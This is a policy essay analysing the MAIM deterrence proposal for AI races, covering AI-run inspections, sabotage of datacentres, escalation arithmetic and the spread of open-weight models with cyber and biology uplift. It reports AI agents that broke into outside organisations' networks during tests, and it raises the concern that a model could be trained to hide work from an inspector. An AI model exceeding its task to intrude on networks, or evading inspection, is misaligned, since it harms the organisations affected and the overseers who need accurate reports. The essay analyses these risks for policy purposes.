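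Some of what an AI inspection would need already exists. Anthropic passes every action of its research agents through an automated monitor, and in August it analysed more than a billion of their decisions, which is more than people could ever read. The company's automation index is a crude version of such an inspection, since Claude reads private records and produces a single figure. But in this case the company being inspected also built the inspector. A rival would want to be sure that nobody had trained the model to overlook certain work, and researchers have no reliable way to rule out such hidden behaviour. The company could also leave the forbidden project out of the records. Of all these techniques, verdict-only inspection by AI would help most in verifying a limit at recursion, but it is probably the furthest from being ready.

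### When inspection exposes targets

A state may refuse to be inspected even when the inspection techniques are good. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure the other side without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions, so states keep arming even though an agreement would be cheaper.

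One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War, where Saddam Hussein had good reason to fear inspections whether or not he was hiding weapons. UN inspectors had to search places that his regime also relied on for its survival. American spies reportedly used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of the places those services used.

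AI inspections would carry less risk in one respect, since satellites already show where the big datacentres are. But an inspector who learned how a site controlled its cooling, or which staff could alter a training run, could begin to plan sabotage. The inspector might also learn how to build better AI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts to METR's report partly by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could hand others "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A company that withholds such details from the public is unlikely to share them with a foreign rival.

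Supporters of MAIM want each side's projects to stay exposed to sabotage, so they might find it useful if an inspection helped a rival plan an attack. But, as with joint off-switches, the host would have to trust its rival not to misuse that power. Letting inspectors check only a few narrow facts, such as the number of chips in a building, would be safer because it would reveal less, but it would also provide less reassurance about recursion.

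### An earlier line at chips and datacentres

Abecassis would therefore move the line back to the factories that make advanced chips or to the concentration of chips in datacentres. Either meets his three conditions clearly better. A recursion would probably need a great many chips, at least at first. Inspectors can count chips, and a number is easy to put into a treaty or a warning. He considers an intermediate line, at AI capable of automating research, but rejects it. A model that is better at programming in general will probably be better at AI research too, and developers cannot reliably predict how capable a model will be or how much they will improve it after training.

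The earlier line also has drawbacks. Abecassis accepts that a strict limit would delay some of the benefits of AI, and like the limits in MIRI's draft treaty, it would have to be lowered as algorithms improved. Companies have also already built datacentres far larger than a strict limit would allow. A rival would therefore have to demand that the United States switch off or dismantle what it already owned, rather than deter it from a future act. Governments find it much harder to give in to such a demand, because everyone can see them do it.

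Hendrycks and Khoja allow for earlier lines. They say that if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to be a safe trigger, the inspections that MAIM encourages could help states set lines with wider margins. They disagree with Abecassis partly about order. He wants a line that states can monitor from the start, while they expect deterrence to begin with a vaguer line and produce the inspections later. Abecassis has the stronger argument, because the first years of deterrence would be the most dangerous if nobody could see the line.

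A compromise might be to limit the compute used to run AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic already measures how it divides its compute. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work, or 12 per cent counting only research that AI carried out. If every laboratory reported similar figures, governments could cap the compute for AI-run research and let companies use the rest to serve customers. Inspectors would still have to stop laboratories from disguising research as customer traffic, but they would not have to judge how much a human supervisor had contributed.

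Before a recursion starts, governments could test how much outsiders can see. The United States could give a team of analysts only what a foreign intelligence service might plausibly obtain, and ask them to estimate how fast each American laboratory was progressing and how much of its research was led by AI. Evaluators embedded in the laboratories would know the answers and could check the estimates. If the analysts could spot a doubling of pace within a few weeks, a red line at recursion would look much more practical. If they missed a doubling, or reported one that hadn't happened, governments would have a strong reason to rely on counting chips instead.

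## Would sabotage work, and would the threat prevent war or cause it?

A government that has detected a forbidden AI project still has to stop it. Critics of MAIM doubt that sabotage would stop such a project for long, and some fear that the threat of sabotage would make war more likely. The same doubts apply to MIRI's draft treaty, whose members could end up disrupting a project in a country that refused to join.

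### What an attack would destroy

Hendrycks and colleagues think large AI projects can't protect themselves, partly because an underground datacentre would take a long time to build. They are probably right that a determined state could damage such a project, but the length of the delay would depend on what the attack destroyed.

The model is the easiest part of a sabotaged AI project to recover. Developers track a model's performance closely and save copies during training, so MIRI's David Abecassis expects them to notice interference and resume training from the last good copy. A developer that found the fault after two weeks would lose about two weeks of training, plus the time needed to work out how the saboteurs got in.

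Chips take longer to replace, and an attacker might try to wreck them through software, as Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges in Iran. Abecassis puts the worm's reach at about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit, and Iran replaced the broken ones and went on enriching uranium. If an attack destroyed 11 per cent of a project's chips and the rest kept working, a training run that should have taken 100 days would take:

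100 ÷ (1 − 0.11) ≈ 112 days

A 12-day delay would not persuade anyone to give up a bid for superintelligence. The comparison with Stuxnet slightly understates what sabotage could do, because Stuxnet's makers wanted it to stay hidden and so had it break centrifuges gradually. An attacker that didn't mind discovery could try to do more damage at once. But AI chips vary in design and sit in many buildings with different operators, who could stop an attack from spreading by cutting the power.

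### Iran's nuclear sites and China's first bomb

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. Those efforts have included open force since June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant under roughly 80 metres of rock. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later put it at one to two years. After the strikes, international inspectors could not account for about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. By March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. Later that year, Perry World House wrote that American and Israeli efforts to destroy the facilities and force Tehran to negotiate away its programme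 had so far failed.

Both sides of the argument can cite this case. Iran has still not tested a bomb after nearly two decades of sabotage, assassinations and air strikes, so repeated attacks may cause a long delay. But the attackers had to keep attacking, and they controlled the skies over a country with no nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither could expect to control the other's skies. A model's weights could also be hidden, like the missing uranium, because they fit on a few hard drives, though the owner would still need a large number of chips to make much use of them.

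The closest precedent for attacking a great power's project is an attack on China's nuclear plants that the United States considered between 1960 and 1964 but decided against. The options included air strikes and raids by agents from Taiwan. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about joint action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the debate from declassified papers in "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'" (2000). A State Department analyst, Robert Johnson, argued in 1964 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. He also thought that China could rebuild, and that the United States might not know where all the plants were.

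He was right to worry about the intelligence. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but the bomb China tested that October used enriched uranium, which they had not thought China could make so soon. Strikes on the suspected plutonium plants might have left the bomb programme largely intact.

The United States held back even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. An attacker enforcing MAIM would face much more danger. But Washington had concluded that it could tolerate a Chinese bomb. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its own independence might accept risks that Kennedy and Johnson refused.

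### The first military attacks on datacentres

On 1 March 2026, during the war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline. It cites the Uptime Institute, which studies datacentre reliability, as calling this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that run datacentres on the largest scale. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages disrupted banking and payments.

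Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that customers can keep running if one fails, but a few drones were enough to defeat that precaution. This supports the claim that datacentres are soft targets. However, Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reports that Amazon responded by urging customers to move critical work out of the region. An AI developer with spare capacity elsewhere could also move its work.

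Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the attack damaged anything of military value. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had chosen one site because Amazon supports American military activities, but PYMNTS notes that reporters could not verify the claim. The newsletter article *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* adds that the US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud and did not disclose whether the strikes had affected it. A state that attacked a rival's recursion would have the same trouble telling whether the attack had worked, and might attack again as a result.

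The strikes also weaken the assumption that governments regard datacentres as off limits. However, Iran was already at war and hit sites in neighbouring countries, so the strikes are poor evidence about whether China would attack a datacentre in Virginia in peacetime.

### How much time sabotage could buy

Michael Mazarr of RAND, who wrote an early critique of MAIM with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. His point would be decisive if an attacker had to hit every target. But Mueller observes, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that an AI industry has many weak points, including chip factories, power supplies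 and staff. Protecting most of these may achieve little, because an attacker can choose one of the others. Both arguments can be right, since an attacker could probably do serious damage but probably couldn't prevent recovery.

Spreading a project across several sites would help it recover from an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer could move training to another site, and that improved methods reduce the need to train a model in one place. Training a single large model across distant datacentres is still inefficient, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. But the AIs doing research in an intelligence recursion could mostly work separately, much like chatbots serving different customers, so a developer could run them in dozens of ordinary datacentres. An attack on the largest site would therefore interrupt the training of the next model more than the research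 behind it.

A longer delay would probably require attacking the supply of new chips. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so such an attack would damage economies worldwide and might well start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

Sabotage can still work if it only delays a project. If the leading state is six months ahead, an attack that delays it by six months lets its rival catch up, provided the leader doesn't respond in kind. If each state delays the other by six months, the gap stays the same, although both have more time to talk.

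In tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, in which people act out an AI race, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both carried on more slowly. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halt AI development in an exercise, though he admits the sample is small. The results also depend on what the exercises' designers think sabotage can do.

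The record suggests that a capable state could delay a rival's project by a few weeks to a couple of years, and would have to keep attacking to delay it for longer. Governments could narrow that range without attacking anyone. For example, a laboratory could rehearse the sudden loss of its largest datacentre and time how long it took to resume training elsewhere. If training resumed within a few days, threatening to strike that site would be a weak deterrent.

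### When a state would go ahead anyway

Whether a threatened delay deters anyone depends on what else the state stands to gain or lose. A simple model treats a bid for superintelligence as a gamble. The state goes ahead if:

(1 − p) × [(1 − r)V − rL] − C − pE > −A

The left side is what it expects from trying, and the right side is what it expects from abstaining. The values below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

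| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that sabotage succeeds | To be found |
| r | Chance of losing control of the AI | 0.1 |
| V | Gain from a superintelligence under control | 100 |
| L | Loss from a superintelligence out of control | 100 |
| C | Cost of the attempt | 5 |
| E | Further harm from escalation if sabotage succeeds | Varies |
| A | Expected loss from abstaining | Varies |

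With these values, the part in square brackets is 90 − 10 = 80. The state stays put once the chance of successful sabotage reaches:

p = (75 + A) ÷ (80 + E)

| Situation | E | A | Chance of success needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state fears neither escalation nor abstaining | 0 | 0 | 94% |
| Sabotage would lead to some further harm | 10 | 0 | 83% |
| The state also fears what happens if it abstains | 10 | 20 | None is high enough |
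| The same fear, but much worse escalation | 50 | 20 | 73% |

In the third case, no threat of sabotage is enough, because the state would rather try and fail than do nothing. This result depends on the formula's assumption that even a failed attempt spares the state the loss it feared from abstaining. That might be true if the crisis wrecked both countries' projects. If the rival's project survived, the state would suffer that loss as well, and sabotage with an 86 per cent chance of success would deter it. Fear still makes the state harder to deter, because without it an 83 per cent chance was enough.

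The last row shows that a more frightening threat can make up for that fear, but only by making a failure of deterrence much worse. Evidence about loss of control could achieve more at less risk. If the state in the second row came to believe it had a 40 per cent chance of losing control, sabotage would need only a 50 per cent chance of success.

Leaders do not decide this way. Abecassis notes that they are often averse to risk and might be put off by a high chance of failure even when the calculation favours going ahead, but he also thinks that fear or ambition could make them unusually reckless. Nothing that happened to Iran suggests that a saboteur could count on an 80 or 90 per cent chance of stopping a great power, so MAIM works only if the would-be leader has other reasons to hold back.

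A state's expected loss from abstaining depends partly on how well sabotage works. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival got superintelligence, is sure the rival will try, and thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the attempt. Its expected loss from abstaining is then 20, as in the table. If it were less confident, that loss would be larger. Doubts about sabotage therefore weaken MAIM in two ways, because they encourage a state that wants to make a bid and frighten a state that would otherwise abstain. If sabotage were very reliable, MAIM itself would provide much of the reassurance that states need to abstain.

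### Reassurance as part of deterrence

Mueller reaches a similar conclusion without algebra. He sorts the ways to prevent an attack into protection, threats and reassurance, and argues that any analysis of deterrence should include reassurance because leaders compare the risks of attacking with what they expect from peace. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and Mueller thinks China's leaders might feel similarly if they faced a decisive defeat in AI. They might also not want to attack, because China could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, copy the results and hope to put them to better use. Sabotage would interfere with that plan.

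Mueller's examples of reassurance include technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies, more openness about AI projects, and deliberately leaving datacentres exposed, as recommended under MAIM. Governments can go back on any of these, so Mueller prefers benefits that continue only as long as the other side behaves well. One such benefit would be an annual chip quota that depended on a clean inspection, though Congress was moving in the opposite direction in late 2026.

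Some of these measures conflict with protection. A state can't make its datacentres as safe as possible and leave them vulnerable to reassure its rivals. Mazarr mostly favours protection. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. Most of all, he wants them to become resilient by dispersing, concealing and hardening their AI sites and by preparing the public for disruption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter rivals' AI weapons. It does not propose winning the race or slowing it down.

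Resilience makes an attack less likely to work, which makes it less tempting but also makes a recursion harder to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues would see hidden, hardened datacentres as a sign that a state was preparing a recursion. They worry mainly about the project that provokes an attack, whereas the RAND researchers worry mainly about the attack itself.

Which risk should worry governments more depends on how quickly AI advances. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no single advance would justify a war. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) likewise treats MAIM as an example of hype about military AI. If Mazarr and Lonergan are right, resilience is the better policy. But if AI systems developing better AI systems could give one state a decisive lead within months, a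 promise not to interfere would mostly help the state that was ahead.

### Whether the threat makes war more likely

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr mainly object that governments would be threatening war over something they could not measure. Each government would study its rival's AI projects with an intensity "verging on paranoia", which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first, while MAIM requires both to stay ready to strike first. A state that completed a superintelligence might also be able to block an attack, which gives its rival a reason to attack before then.

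Wildeford and Delaney worry that the target could deter the sabotage. The United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack, which Wildeford and Delaney take to include cyberattacks. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, they could ignore China's threats of sabotage and carry on developing AI.

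A small, secret attack would be less likely to bring nuclear retaliation. But Mueller observes that the attacks easiest to hide may also do the least damage, and that no state could bomb American datacentres anonymously. He adds that even a threat to retaliate against the attacker's own AI projects might not deter an attack, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own projects to destroy a rival's more valuable ones.

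Threats of cyber sabotage are also hard to make credible. A country can test a nuclear weapon to show that it works, but a government that proves it can get into a rival's datacentre also shows the rival what to fix. It would have to keep its best methods secret and hope the rival believed they existed. The rival might also fix the vulnerability by accident in a routine software update, so a government that had found a way in would be under some pressure to use it while it could.

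Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers belong to any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM's talks and inspections would reduce them.

Some evidence suggests that states would turn to sabotage without being told to. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop whoever was ahead. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) uses game theory to model the race. In its simplest version, where each side chooses only once, both choose sabotage. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up and threaten everyone, such as misuse or loss of control. Neither a board game nor a model can show what real governments would do, but both support the claim that the temptation to sabotage comes from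 the race itself.

Adopting MAIM could still do harm. A government that relied on it would have to prepare ways into its rival's datacentres in peacetime and leave its own open to attack, which it might not otherwise do. The leading state could also strike first at a state that was preparing to sabotage it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider both wars that states start to secure the advantages of AI for themselves and wars they start to deny those advantages to others. Most of the debate about MAIM concerns only the second kind.

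At least neither side has to strike first to avoid losing the ability to strike, since a state can usually still sabotage its rival's project after its own has been attacked. MAIM combined with talks and inspections would probably be safer than a race without them. If it relies on threats alone, the fears raised in the RAND paper seem justified, and in late 2026 the talks had barely begun.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

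Governments practising MAIM would have to work out whether an intrusion was an attack, a warning or an accident. Two events in 2026 suggest this would be difficult.

The first was a series of break-ins by AI agents. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their systems had unexpectedly got into other organisations' networks during internal tests. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report says the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face of 11 to 13 July. Anthropic took longer; Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the company had just disclosed breaches of three organisations, in tests going back to April.

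Suppose that OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese AI laboratory instead. Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to an American company before the company knew about it. If Beijing had asked Washington for an explanation during that week, American officials would have sincerely denied any involvement, and the evidence would have made them look like liars. Under MAIM, Beijing could also have readily explained the intrusion as an early step on the escalation ladder, because those steps look like unexplained intrusions into AI datacentres.

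A real saboteur could also exploit the confusion by blaming a runaway agent. Wildeford and Delaney warned in 2025 that AI could imitate another country's methods, and that a swarm of agents might have no clear operator to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't require attribution. This is a good point about the decision to start a recursion, but it is less helpful after an attack, when an angry government has to decide whether to retaliate and against whom.

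James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, sees a possible benefit in this kind of uncertainty. When a military system fails, its owner may not know whether hackers or its own engineers are to blame. If both sides have this problem, each will be less sure that a complicated operation would work, and so a little less willing to start one. The same doubt would make a would-be saboteur more cautious and the owner of a failed training run more suspicious.

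### The false report about a Chinese ship

The second event involved an AI error. Biddle, citing CNN, writes that in the spring of 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report. The report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

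Biddle's headline that AI almost started a war is probably too strong. Stopping a Chinese ship by force would have been a serious confrontation, but it would have taken several more bad decisions to turn it into a war. Officials can also make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none.

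The *Yinhe* dispute ended because people could open the containers. A government that received a false report of a recursion in a Chinese datacentre couldn't check it that way unless China let inspectors in, and it might believe it had only a few months to act. Its analysts would also very likely be using AI to sort through satellite images and intercepted messages, as the analyst in 2026 used AI to write a report. The government could require a second team to check any finding that might lead to an attack, using the original evidence and without seeing the AI's summary.

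Mistakes about intrusions may be easier to reduce. Laboratories could keep a record of everything their agents send to outside networks, so that officials could check a foreign accusation in hours instead of waiting a week for a laboratory to recognise its own software. Laboratories need these records anyway to catch agents that exceed their instructions, and the United States could require them without an agreement with China.

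## Can dangerous AI capabilities be kept from spreading?

An intruder in a government's networks may be a criminal using a capable AI model downloaded from the internet, rather than a rival state or a runaway agent. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the most dangerous models, and large numbers of AI chips, away from rogue actors. This is worthwhile only if wide access helps attackers more than defenders, and if officials can slow the spread for long enough to matter.

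### Who gains from wide access

Hendrycks and colleagues would let a dual-use technology spread if it mainly helped defenders, and restrict it if it mainly helped attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They count biology and the hacking of infrastructure among the uses that favour attackers. The operator of a power station, for example, may be unable to fix a software flaw because the plant can't stop running, or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend.

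Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has shown how much AI can help a defender that updates quickly. With early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase both to more capable models and to better ways of directing them and filtering out their mistakes.

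But a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built eight working attacks from them on its own. Open-weight models can do this too. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A browser maker can get a fix to users very quickly, but the owner of an old water-treatment plant may not install one for years.

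Hendrycks and colleagues therefore seem right about infrastructure that owners rarely patch, but their argument is weaker for software that updates itself. Biology is more like rarely patched infrastructure, because people can't download an update against a new virus.

### The case for open models

Supporters of open models answer that defenders need good tools too. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, calls this overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both may be right, since most hospitals lack the kind of engineers Hugging Face has, who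 can use a large model during an attack.

Open weights also allow wider scrutiny. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says some safety research is impossible without them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that users can run an open model privately, without worrying that its developer will change or withdraw it. But scrutiny achieves less for open models than for open-source software. When a volunteer finds a bug in an open program, everyone can install the fix, but if a researcher finds that a published model will help to make a weapon, nobody can remove that ability from the copies already downloaded.

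The political argument against restricting models is harder to answer. If a few companies hold all the best models, they and their governments decide who may use them. Countries without leading laboratories already rely on open models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* cites Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0, built on a DeepSeek model, and Singapore's Sea-Lion, built on Alibaba's Qwen. A licensing system that protected the world from terrorists could also leave these countries dependent on Washington or Beijing.

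In "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging an open model by how much it adds to what attackers could already do with search engines and other tools. This is a fair test, but they found too little research to apply it. Later evidence is clearer for hacking than for biology.

The proposed ban on publishing expert-level virology models would not affect most open models. A developer might also be able to publish a model without the dangerous skill. In "Deep Ignorance" (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The model was about as good at other subjects as one trained on unfiltered data, and 10,000 steps of further training on such texts did not restore the missing knowledge. But it had only 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open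 models, and it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied.

### How far open models trail

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI's July study tested only hacking, using 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI also compared models' cyber skills in October.

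| Test | Open model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
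| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap in AISI's tests was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and appears to have narrowed only slightly since. AISI did not try hard to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, but its simulated networks had nobody defending them. The newsletter Interconnects also warns that comparisons like these are incomplete because they use simple, standard set-ups instead of the coding tools that companies train their models to use.

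None of these tests measures how far open models trail in biology. They also measure the lag from a closed model's release, although the company may have had the model for months before that. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then tested a newer open model, Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models, and that it helped with attacks without refusing.

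### What novices managed in a laboratory

The best evidence on biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work through harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught participants the methods or told them which materials they needed.

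Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

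This is reassuring about AI in mid-2025, though less so than the main result suggests. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, so that 10 of the 77 had finished, the difference would still not have been statistically significant. The participants also worked alone. A terrorist group could spend years on the work and recruit a trained biologist, and one such group, Aum Shinrikyo, had several scientists.

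Most newer results come from tests on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and sometimes beat experts. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 when planning dangerous procedures with AI and 0.37 without it, although none of their plans was fully workable. Nobody appears to have published a large laboratory trial with 2026 models.

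In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the trial similarly notes that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that it was unclear what this meant for a novice at a laboratory bench. A ban based on written tests would already cover models that made little measurable difference in the laboratory. Repeating the trial with current models would show whether this is still true, especially if it included people with some training, gave participants more time, and let one group use only an open model.

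### Smuggled chips and cheaper training

Controls on chips have not stopped large-scale smuggling. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips, less than 4 per cent of the middle estimate for 2024.

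In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with diverting servers to China. They alleged that the group had set out dummy servers to fool inspectors, a tactic that is a problem for any scheme that relies on counting chips. Grunewald and Fist noted that the United States had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia.

The known buyers in these cases were in China, and there is no public evidence that a terrorist group has assembled a large cluster. But a small group would need far fewer chips than China. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. For H100 chips working at half their rated speed for 100 days, that comes to:

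5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.5 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1,360 chips

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If that is right, the number of chips needed falls just as fast.

| Years after January 2026 | H100s needed for 100 days | Approximate cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,360 | $42 million |
| 1 | 450 | $14 million |
| 2 | 150 | $5 million |
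| 3 | 50 | $1.6 million |

The true cost would be higher, because developers also pay for staff, data and failed experiments. Few terrorists know how to train a large model, either. Still, the table suggests that chip controls can keep a given ability out of reach for only a few years. Performance usually rises with computing power, but Epoch AI's figures include an exception. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4, which came out less than seven months earlier and may have taken 86 times as much computation. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and Kimi's developers may have learned from other companies' models, but officials could not safely assume that a small cluster was harmless.

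Chip controls do even less against rogue actors who download a model instead of training one. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The controls may still limit how many AI agents a pariah state can run at once.

### What defenders could do in the time

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability on 1 January and open models followed four to seven months later, defenders would have until between May and August to prepare.

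| Defence | Time it might take | Ready by August? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix newly found flaws in a browser | Weeks | Yes |
| Make more DNA suppliers check their orders | Months, once a law required it | Possibly |
| Develop and authorise a vaccine | About 11 months for the first covid-19 vaccines | No |
| Replace damaged transformers in a power grid | Sometimes years | No |
| Replace old control software in factories and utilities | Years or decades | No |

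The vaccine row is optimistic, because nobody can start on a vaccine before knowing the pathogen. Protective masks and better air filters would work against many pathogens, so governments could buy them in advance. But equipping a whole country would probably take longer than seven months.

AI also adds to the work of patching software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed software flaws after Mythos Preview appeared. Each disclosure helps owners who install the fix promptly and endangers those who don't.

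A delay of four to seven months therefore mainly helps organisations that were nearly ready. Defenders would have longer if developers gave them early access, as Anthropic did with Mozilla, or if governments started on the slow defences before any model had the dangerous ability. A ban on publishing models could also lengthen the delay, because it was measured while developers were free to publish. A ban that held for three years would allow time for much of what the table lists, but it would fail as soon as one capable developer published a model or had one stolen.

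### Whether China and the United States want the same thing

Like the United States, China has reason to fear terrorists, but it also has strong reasons to keep publishing models. Homeland Security News Wire points out that open models let Chinese technology spread abroad without an export licence, despite American efforts to slow China down. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for more openness in AI. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi asked for security and control in the same speech, and thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance these with openness. That month, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that officials had discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

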